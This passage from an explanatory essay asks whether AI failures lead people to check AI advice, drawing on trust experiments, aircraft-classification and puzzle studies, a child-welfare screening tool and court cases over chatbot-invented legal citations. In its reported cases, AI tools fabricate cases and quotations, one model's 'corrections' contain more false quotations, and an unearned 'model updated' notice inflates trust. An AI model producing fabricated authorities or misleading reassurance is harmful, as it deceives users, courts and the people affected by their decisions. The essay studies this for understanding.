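*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) included the missing comparison. Its 300 participants judged an AI's identifications of shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten images, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Nobody told participants which answers were right, but they could spot mistakes on familiar images, such as a mislabelled rectangle or octopus. They used the AI's performance on those images to decide whether to believe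 it about the obscure ones.

During the bad phase, trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale for shapes, and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Before the last ten images, participants saw an apology, a promise to improve, a denial of fault, a notice that the model had been updated, or no message. Better performance alone restored only part of the lost trust. The update notice raised trust to about 0.7 points higher than in the group without a message, and higher than it had been before the errors. One participant wrote, "I trusted it almost completely again after it informed me of technical improvements."

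An apology did significantly better than a denial, but Pareek and colleagues do not report that it did significantly better than silence. The update notice worked better, perhaps because it gave people a reason to expect different performance. Yet the AI was equally accurate in the first and last phases, so its record did not justify more trust than before. This supports the earlier suspicion that promising a better version can weaken people's reaction to a failure.

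### An illustration in numbers

A simple model shows how the length of the wary period interacts with a system's error rate. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let trust, T, lie between 0 and 1. Each success closes 5% of the gap between T and 1, and each failure removes 30% of T:

- after a success, T becomes T + 0.05(1 − T);
- after a failure, T becomes 0.7T.

One failure lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.63, which is 0.37 below full trust (1.0). Each success then closes 5% of the remaining gap, so trust is back at 0.90 after 26 successes, when the gap is just under 0.10 (0.37 × 0.95²⁶). The first success adds almost 0.02 and the last about 0.005, so trust recovers quickly at first and then more slowly, as Martell and colleagues observed.

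If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, trust is below its former level for about 26 of them. Later failures would start from trust close to 1, and trust would then pass 0.90 again after 22 successes, so the total would change little. If the system fails once in 20 uses, the next failure usually comes before trust has recovered. If those failures came at exactly regular intervals, trust would settle into a cycle between about 0.59 and 0.85 and never reach 0.90.

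The pattern is the same when failures happen at random. If each use has a probability p of failing, long-run average trust is (1 − p)/(1 + 5p).

| Error rate | Average trust | Errors within 26 uses of the last one | Errors per 100,000 uses that come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.76 | 74% | about 1,320 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 23% | about 770 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 2.6% | about 97 |

When a system is more reliable, people are wary less of the time, so they are less likely to be wary when the next error comes. With one error in 1,000 uses, about 97% of errors happen after people's trust has already recovered. The more reliable system still makes far fewer errors, and the last column shows that fewer of them catch people off guard, so it is no more dangerous overall. But visible failures do almost nothing to protect people from its remaining errors, so people would probably not be on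 guard for a rare but very costly one.

Slower recovery would weaken this result but not reverse it. If each success closed only 1% of the gap, trust would take 131 successes to recover, and people would be wary about 13% of the time at an error rate of one in 1,000.

Clustered errors would change the result more. The fault in the Allegheny tool produced wrong scores for a period, and in such a case, wariness after the first error could help people catch the next. The model also assumes that people recognise every failure. If they miss one, they may count it as a success, and their trust will rise when it should fall.

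### When should trust come back?

Renewed trust can be reasonable, because losing trust is sometimes a mistake. If a system is known to be wrong once in 20 uses, one more error is to be expected, and someone who stops using the system because of it may do worse. In the betting game, participants who had seen five confident errors later earned about 4.0 cents a round, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group, although the AI was by then performing equally well for both. Those who had seen the errors couldn't have known that the AI had improved, so their caution was reasonable even though it cost them money.

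Trust should also return when someone has found the cause of a failure, fixed it and tested the repair. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the participants who trusted the AI more in the last phase were right that it had improved, and the familiar images gave them evidence of this.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 97% chance of getting through 26 uses without an error, but a system that fails once in 20 still has a 26% chance. Seeing 26 successes in a row therefore raises the odds that a user has the better system rather than the worse one by a factor of less than four. A user would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident, from that run alone, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. A long record from before the failure can supply some of that evidence, unless the failure was a sign that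 the system had changed.

Suppose technicians at the Allegheny hotline repair a faulty query and show a worker that the tool now scores old cases correctly. She has good grounds to trust it again that day. Twenty-six uneventful reports would give her much weaker grounds, because a report she wrongly closed may also be uneventful.

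## Does lower trust make people check more?

A user who has just seen a system fail may be wary of it for a while, but this helps only if it leads her to catch more of the system's errors. She could instead reject more of its advice without checking it, and if the system is usually right, most of the advice she rejected would be right too.

Good scrutiny means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One user has grown suspicious and rejects 25 of them at random. Another checks them and also rejects 25, but 16 of the recommendations they reject are wrong.

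| User | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Rejects a quarter at random | 20 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| Rejects mostly wrong advice | 9 | 16 | 4 | 87 |

The suspicious user and the checker both accept 75 recommendations, so they can't be distinguished by acceptance rate. But the checker can tell right advice from wrong, while the suspicious user just rejects more advice and would have made more correct decisions by accepting all of it. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting wrong advice gains a correct decision and rejecting right advice loses one, so rejection improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong. That is very unlikely if someone rejects advice at random from a system that is right 80% of the time.

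To find out whether lost trust has become scrutiny, researchers need to record how people respond to right and wrong advice separately.

### Cadets and aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States. To match the cadets, the researchers included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

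Participants had only seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right, and they described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

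The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which people could settle the answer by looking carefully at the picture.

| Share of all AI-advice trials in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer to follow right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for people's backgrounds. The cadets accepted less wrong advice and did not appear to reject more right advice, as would be expected if they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

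The second row of the table is hard to interpret, though, and less reliable than the result for wrong advice. Only about half of these trials contained right advice, so the percentages imply that people failed to switch to a right answer roughly nine times out of ten. Many of them had probably already answered correctly. The paper counts advice as followed only when someone changes their answer to match it, and its totals suggest that people who were already right were counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

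A good measure of how often people reject correct advice would be valuable, because rejecting it can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

The cadets did better than the public even though their overall trust in AI was slightly higher, at 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than humans, but in the researchers' statistical model, people's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

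The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the source was well tested (8.5%) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study did not assign training at random. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Still, people who can recognise an aircraft themselves can check the AI's answer against their own.

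### Workers who had other evidence

The Allegheny hotline workers could also check the scores against the call they had heard and the family's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers often departed from the scores that the faulty queries had distorted.

The tool changed which families the workers chose to investigate, so they were not simply ignoring it. Of the reports that the corrected scores would have labelled "mandatory screen-in", they screened in 58% before they had the tool and 71% afterwards. The share of all reports that they screened in stayed at about 45%.

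When the fault made a high-risk report's score too low, the workers largely recognized the risk anyway. They screened in reports that should have had a mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Investigators' later findings give some independent support for these decisions. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the families for services if the tool had understated their risk, but only 15% of the others. Workers had screened in the understated cases about twice as often as the rest, which they would not have done if they had merely distrusted the scores and rejected them at random. However, investigators visited only the families that workers had screened in, so these outcomes cannot show how many reports the workers wrongly closed.

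This is good evidence that people can keep checking an automated tool. The workers were making real decisions about children over 17 months, and no researcher was prompting them to look for errors. But nothing suggests that they checked because they had lost trust in the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead credit the workers' access to the records, time to inspect them and earlier experience of working without a score.

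The tool may also have helped by showing only a score, without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had shown the data behind the score, the workers might have spotted the fault. But they might instead have trusted the summary and not opened the records.

### Do money and feedback help?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and usually a chatbot to consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

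The third experiment tested whether people could do better with bonuses and feedback. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got no bonuses or feedback.

| When people consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
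| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |

With the bonus and feedback, people rejected twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed more of its right ones, so they did not become more suspicious of everything it told them. At these rates, people given the earlier example's 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations would reject about 14 without the bonus and feedback and 15 with them, but the number of wrong recommendations they caught would rise from 4 to more than 8. Someone who measured only how often people followed the AI would miss almost all of this improvement. These numbers are only an illustration, because about half of the chatbot's answers in the experiment were wrong, and people may be less alert when errors are rarer.

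Even with the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 58% of the time. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles it was set to get wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

Some of what Shaw and Nave call surrender may be ordinary mistakes. They infer surrender when someone follows the chatbot's wrong answer, but that person could have worked through the puzzle and made the same tempting mistake. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles.

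The researchers did not test the bonus and the feedback separately. This matters because users of real systems often don't learn of each error promptly, as these participants did. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the money. They asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question.

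| | AI available, no money | AI available, money | No AI, no money | No AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 2% | 8% | 32% | 41% |
| Answered correctly | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |

People with money at stake asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. They relied on it less and did better, but would have done even better without it. Marcoccia and colleagues found much the same when the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as answers now do in many search engines.

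People had less to check the AI's advice against on the film questions than on the puzzles. A puzzle contains the information needed to solve it, but someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform can't work it out by reasoning. The best response to doubtful advice is then often to admit not knowing, which people with access to an AI seldom did.

Asking people to think harder does not always help either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested interface features meant to make users question an AI's plans and drafts. People were most accurate at judging whether the AI's work contained errors when they used a feature called "Assumptions", but they were less accurate with one called "WhatIf" than with no such feature. They were also generally less accurate on tasks that contained errors than on those that did not.

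### Do people who trust AI less check it more?

The best evidence that lower trust makes people check more comes from a survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). It collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 people who used it in office and professional work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

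The survey relies on people's own accounts of their work, so it doesn't show that losing confidence in AI would make someone start checking. People may feel confident in an AI because they give it easy tasks, which also need less thought. The survey also defines critical thinking more broadly than scrutiny, including setting goals and refining prompts as well as verifying answers against outside sources.

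Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern in behaviour. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. But they measured trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported lower trust because they had noticed the chatbot's mistakes. Neither study tested whether lowering people's trust made them check more.

### Why do people use what they distrust?

In Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll, 51% of respondents used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, but only about 21% trusted AI-generated information most of the time. Even if everyone in that 21% used AI for research, about 30% of all respondents would have used it without trusting it most of the time. Some of them may check everything they find, but these figures don't measure checking.

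Time pressure is one reason lower trust may do little, because a hurried user may doubt a chatbot's answer and still not find a better one. Lee and colleagues identified time pressure as a barrier to critical thinking. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit did not make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit), but it made them worse at replacing those answers with correct ones. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one about 20% of the time. Under the time limit they did so only 6% of the time, and more than twice as often they rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave a wrong answer of their own.

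Employers can also keep distrust from leading to more checking. Lee and colleagues found that the scope of people's jobs sometimes discouraged critical thinking. If a manager sets targets assuming that staff will use AI, an employee who doubts its output may have to choose between checking it and meeting the target. Staff also need to know enough to check, and some workers in the survey struggled to improve the AI's responses on unfamiliar subjects.

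Leaving an answer unchecked can be sensible when the stakes are low. Suppose checking takes five minutes and always reveals any error. A user who cares only about her own time should check when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time it would waste, is more than five minutes. If she thinks 5% of answers are wrong, she should check only when an error would waste more than 100 minutes. If a scandal then raises her estimate to 20%, the threshold falls to 25 minutes, so she should start checking answers whose errors would waste between 25 and 100 minutes. She was already checking the most important answers, and she may still have no reason to check the answer to a quick question about a recipe.

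This reasoning fails when the error harms someone else. A hotline worker who wrongly closes a report may lose no time, while a child is seriously harmed. If she weighed only her own time, she would check far too little, however much she distrusted the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. Courts can likewise hold lawyers accountable by penalizing them for filing a chatbot's mistaken citations unchecked.

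## Did publicised fake citations make lawyers and courts check?

Courts are a good place to test whether a famous failure makes people check. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and judges can fine or suspend a lawyer who cites one. A lawyer can easily check that a decision exists by looking it up in a legal database. Lawyers were doing this long before chatbots, so lost skill is unlikely to explain why some don't check now.

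### The first famous case

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers suing an airline filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, sanctioned them on 22 June 2023. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

The story spread widely, and other courts had cited the ruling more than 260 times by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison predicted in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he wrote that he had "naively assumed" this. He had just seen a list of 116 such cases, 20 of them from that month.

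Lawyers also had warnings from outside the news. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that judges had issued standing orders on AI, ethics bodies had published opinions on it, and lawyers could take courses about it.

### How many cases have there been?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the list that Willison saw, which tracks decisions from around the world. He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The totals below come from Willison; Fortune (2026); an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026); and Robert's ABA Journal interview with Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

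| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 24 May 2026 | 1,459 |
| June 2026 | 1,600 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The total grew more than twelvefold in the first of these years. Fortune reported that cases appeared two or three times a month before Charlotin began the project and about five times a day by May 2026.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 526 US cases in 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026. The total of 1,100 fits AFP's June figure of 1,116 US cases from all years. A separate count of federal court cases in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* also shows a steep rise, with 367 in all of 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

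The number of cases has since fallen. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The daily rate fell from about five to about four by the summer, and to between two and three in the autumn.

Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total grew by about 730 between June and late November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 640 of these, even counting all of June's cases. The rest were probably older decisions that he found late. If so, the most recent quarters are the least complete, and the autumn figure is likely to rise.

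### What the counts leave out

Neither the rise nor the fall shows directly whether lawyers check more. The number of recorded cases is the product of four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts containing a fake × share of those fakes that the filer misses × share of filed fakes that a court notices and reports

Only the third one measures the filer's own checking. The invented figures below show how misleading the total can be. For simplicity, they assume that each faulty draft contains one fake citation.

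| | Early year | Later year | Later year, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts containing a fake | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Fakes caught before filing | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Filings containing a fake | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) | 500 (0.5%) |
| Filed fakes noticed and reported | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 200 | 100 |

Recorded cases rise tenfold between the early year and the later one, although lawyers check more carefully and the error rate per filing halves. With better AI, recorded cases fall by half even though lawyers have become less careful.

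More lawyers are using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain a twelvefold rise by itself, though people may also be using AI for more of their filings.

Courts and opponents are probably noticing more errors too. According to a 2025 article in Above the Law, before the scandals judges seldom even mentioned Rule 11, the federal rule on lawyers' responsibility for what they file, when a lawyer misquoted a case. If publicity made judges quicker to look for errors and punish them, some of the growth in recorded cases reflects greater scrutiny. But that scrutiny would come from judges reading briefs that the lawyers who signed them should have checked first. Charlotin also relies partly on referrals, which probably became more common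 as his database became better known.

About 60% of the US cases involve people representing themselves. They may never have heard of *Mata*, and professional warnings and courses were not aimed at them, so their filings are weak evidence of whether lawyers learned from the scandal. But cases involving lawyers have also multiplied. Pfefferkorn found 114 in the database in October 2025. UNC Law Library's figures for the start of June 2026 show 1,058 US cases, with about 40% attributed to lawyers, which works out to roughly 420.

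Counts of fake citations miss many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reports that six US courts noted fake citations or quotations on a single day in March. It adds that judges may miss other fakes, notice them without commenting, or comment in a ruling that never reaches the legal databases. Counts may also include human mistakes. One entry in Charlotin's database concerns an insurer's filing that a judge had found suspicious, but the court later accepted an audit suggesting that the mistakes were human.

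Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and attributes their recent decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is not evidence that lawyers have started checking. The decline may even make lawyers more complacent.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Checking whether a case exists takes a minute, but finding a false quotation requires opening a real case and reading it. An analysis relayed by Legal Reader found that 53% of 3,609 errors were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations. If AI systems now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, recorded errors could fall faster than actual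 errors.

A better test would be to take a random sample of briefs from before and after a well-publicised sanction, look up every citation, and compare the share of briefs that contain a fake. Researchers would also need to know how often the AI tools of each period produced fakes, because better tools could reduce that share even if lawyers checked no more than before.

### People who had already been warned

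Some lawyers filed more fake citations after someone had pointed out their earlier ones, a pattern that individual cases can show but the totals cannot. These lawyers knew about the problem from their own experience and had a strong reason to check.

In Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief, according to the AFP report. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, because he believed it was accurate. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven false or misrepresented quotations. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".

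The lawyer understood that the quotations were wrong, having noticed the errors himself or at least heard about them from the clerk. But he deferred to a chatbot again to fix them.

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent. He promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. The state's supreme court sanctioned him in April 2026. In June, Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reported that lawyers for an American campaign group were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them.

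These stories show that a warning can fail even when it is personal and recent, but they don't show how often that happens. A lawyer who was embarrassed once and has looked up every citation since will not appear in the news or in Charlotin's database. In Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, only five lawyers were implicated more than once, and one of them faced accusations in four cases within 30 days. The low number of repeat offenders could mean that most lawyers learn from being caught, but many of the cases were recent, so there had been little time to catch anyone again.

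Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so this does not by itself show that their lawyers are more careless. But these lawyers have fewer colleagues to read their drafts, and Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support. In many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI could make mistakes at all. News of earlier fake citations did not lead those lawyers to check their own because it never reached them.

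### A judge's corrected order

Judges have made the same mistake as lawyers. On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers objected that his order named the wrong parties and referred to made-up material, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026). Wingate replaced the order without explaining the errors.

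That October he told a US senator that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. In his letter, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), he wrote that drafts in his office normally went through several reviews, including citation checks, and that this one had been published by mistake. He also promised changes. The post describes a similar failure by a New Jersey judge, in which an intern used ChatGPT even though the judge's office had already banned generative AI for legal research.

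Wingate's replacement order also contained an invented citation, and he incorporated that order into a later injunction. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals as saying that the citation came to light only at oral argument, more than a year after the first order. The court threw out the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* on 22 October 2026 and gave the case to another judge.

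In passages reprinted by National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the appeals court also faulted Wingate for getting the law wrong and for cutting the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Removing a visible error is much easier than reconsidering the conclusion it supported. The case does not show whether the changes Wingate promised in October 2025 would have worked, because he issued the replacement order before describing them.

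### Two cases at the Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, has twice admitted that its lawyers cited authorities that did not exist. Both admissions came after a prominent High Court warning to English lawyers. In June 2025, the court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two sets of filings, one with 18 fake cases and the other with five. The court found that there was already plenty of professional guidance and asked leaders of the profession to do more. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst offenders could face criminal charges, as The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice* reported.

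The first CPS case, *Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova*, was an extradition dispute that the High Court decided in July 2026. The CPS cited two nonexistent decisions in a written argument, and a barrister working for it repeated them in another document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody noticed the fake citations when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. Barristers on both sides separately discovered them before the full hearing, according to Law Gazette.

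The CPS thought AI had probably produced the false citations, but told the court that the "operative cause was human error", because a lawyer had failed to verify them. Rowe also reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer and found no concerns.

Courts hold lawyers responsible for whatever they file, including cases invented by an AI. This gives lawyers a reason to check even an AI they trust. But when a court blames the lawyer, other lawyers may conclude that the problem was one careless colleague and see no need to change how they work.

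The second CPS case became public in November 2026. A senior prosecutor had relied in the High Court on a decision that did not exist, probably taken from an AI summary in an internet search, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, relaying a Guardian report. She said she had meant to cite a real ruling from 15 years earlier, an explanation two judges called unsatisfactory. The false citation did not change the outcome. CPS policy already required human review of AI output.

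This prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI. A summary at the top of search results is easier to mistake for ordinary research than a chatbot is, so someone reading one may be less likely to remember a warning about chatbots.

### Are the penalties large enough?

Some penalties are now severe. UIC Law Library describes a case in which a federal appeals court fined lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay more than $30,000 in their opponents' legal fees. In Alabama, a federal judge suspended a lawyer from practising in the judge's district for three months. In Oregon, a court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims after repeated violations, including fake citations, so the clients lost their case.

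Most penalties are much smaller, and many courts only issue a warning. Legal Reader reports just over $1.15 million in recorded fines and other payments, which would average about $1,000 per case across 1,100 US cases. If lawyers accounted for 40% of those cases and paid the full amount, their average would be about $2,600 per case.

This may be a weak deterrent. In the "better AI" column of the invented figures, 5% of drafts contain a fake and courts notice 20% of those that are filed, so a lawyer who never checked would have a 1% chance of a penalty for each brief. For a $2,600 penalty, the expected cost is $26 a brief, much less than the value of an hour spent looking up citations. For a $50,000 penalty, it is $500, which could make the hour worthwhile.

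Lawyers caught with fake citations face more than fines. Charlotin told AFP that their credibility ends up "in tatters", though some still win because they were right about the law. A lawyer who thinks she will never be caught may ignore these consequences. A larger fine will do little to change her mind, but more frequent detection might.

### Who checks now?

The best evidence for self-correction comes from opponents rather than the lawyer who files the brief. Opponents have a strong incentive to look for fake citations, because finding one damages the other side. They caught the errors in Wingate's first order, and the defendants in the Oregon case flagged fakes repeatedly. In a Minnesota case listed by Charlotin, a bank identified the fakes in a filing by a man representing himself, who admitted using an AI drafting tool and apologised.

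Courts have changed their rules too. UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026, Florida's supreme court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Interim guidance for the US federal courts recommends that judges and their staff independently verify everything AI produces. But the courts' administrative office told the Senate that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally, so it will be hard to tell whether the guidance is working. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that in England, the Civil Justice Council has proposed that witnesses in civil cases declare that no AI tool generated or influenced their statements.

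Court rules on AI do not guarantee that lawyers follow them. Canada's Federal Court already required lawyers to declare their use of AI when it decided *Hussein v. Canada* in 2025. Tumbridge reports in *Can artificial intelligence be trusted for legal research?* that a lawyer in that case apparently relied on an AI tool built for immigration law and still cited fake cases. A judge who sees a declaration knows to be careful, but lawyers can sign one as routinely as they accept the AI's draft. A requirement to provide a copy of every cited case, or a working link to it, would be harder to meet without looking the cases up.

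Legal publishers made a more durable change. In *Mata*, Judge Castel had attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first published its text, with working links, some to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, and both now put a warning on rulings that discuss fake citations. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer and warned about invented cases.

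The publishers built this safeguard into their ordinary work, so it does not depend on anyone staying suspicious of AI. Automated citation checkers could give lawyers a similar safeguard. Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records, and Charlotin has built his own checker. Such tools are good at finding cases that don't exist, but a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch. A lawyer who takes a clean result as proof that the brief is sound may never read the cases it cites.

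Checks by opponents also protect people unequally. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case from November 2025, a lawyer cited three invented cases against someone who had no lawyer. The judge fined the lawyer $500 and noted that no opponent had been capable of pointing out the fakes. The court had to track them down itself, and said it could have spent that time on the merits of that case and others.

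## Have public scandals made governments take decisions back from automated systems?

A lawyer who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but people whose benefits depend on a government system usually can't ask for a human official instead. They have to act on their distrust through courts, elections and the press. To restore human scrutiny, a scandal over one system would also have to make officials more careful with others, or governments would adopt another automated system.

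### Does one failure discredit other systems?

People seem to generalise from one government algorithm's mistakes to other government algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, 300 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population in sex, age and ethnicity, read a news story about benefit miscalculations in Britain that had left claimants hungry and in debt. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistakes, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate Social Security benefits in Arkansas, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person.

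This is a modest difference of 0.35 standard deviations. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would expect more errors roughly 60% of the time. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology.

No group read a story without a failure, so the experiment can't show how much the story lowered expectations. Some of the gap could come from existing distrust of algorithms. In later experiments, the researchers told all participants that 35–40% of such calculations were wrong, to give both groups the same starting expectation, and the gap remained.

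Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as similar to one another. When they told readers that states bought their algorithms from different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the average rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64. This was not significantly different from the rating for a person in the same condition, which was 4.45.

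These results support the hope that a scandal in one agency can restore scrutiny elsewhere, because it could make the public wary of systems that have not yet failed. Politicians may also have to answer to people the system did not harm. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021), in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, asked 1,460 American adults to judge governments that used algorithms in child welfare or criminal justice. Bias in the algorithm lowered their ratings of the government by about a third of a standard deviation, and opacity by about a quarter. Ratings fell across the political spectrum, even among people whom the system would not affect.

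Longoni and colleagues asked 201 people who had or were expecting children whether they would apply for a family benefit if they needed it. Those who had read about a failed algorithm, and whose own state also used one, were less willing to apply than those who had read about a failed official. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", the first group averaged 3.97 and the second 2.93. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that some people would respond to a bad algorithm by going without money they were entitled to, which would not make officials check later decisions.

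Governments may also be able to calm the public just by promising human oversight. In another experiment, people who had read about a failed algorithm rated how likely a second algorithm was to make errors, and the average was 5.39. The average fell to 4.30 if a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help, slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone. The promise of human oversight removed the spillover from the first algorithm's failure, although participants did not know whether the person would check anything.

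### Three scandals

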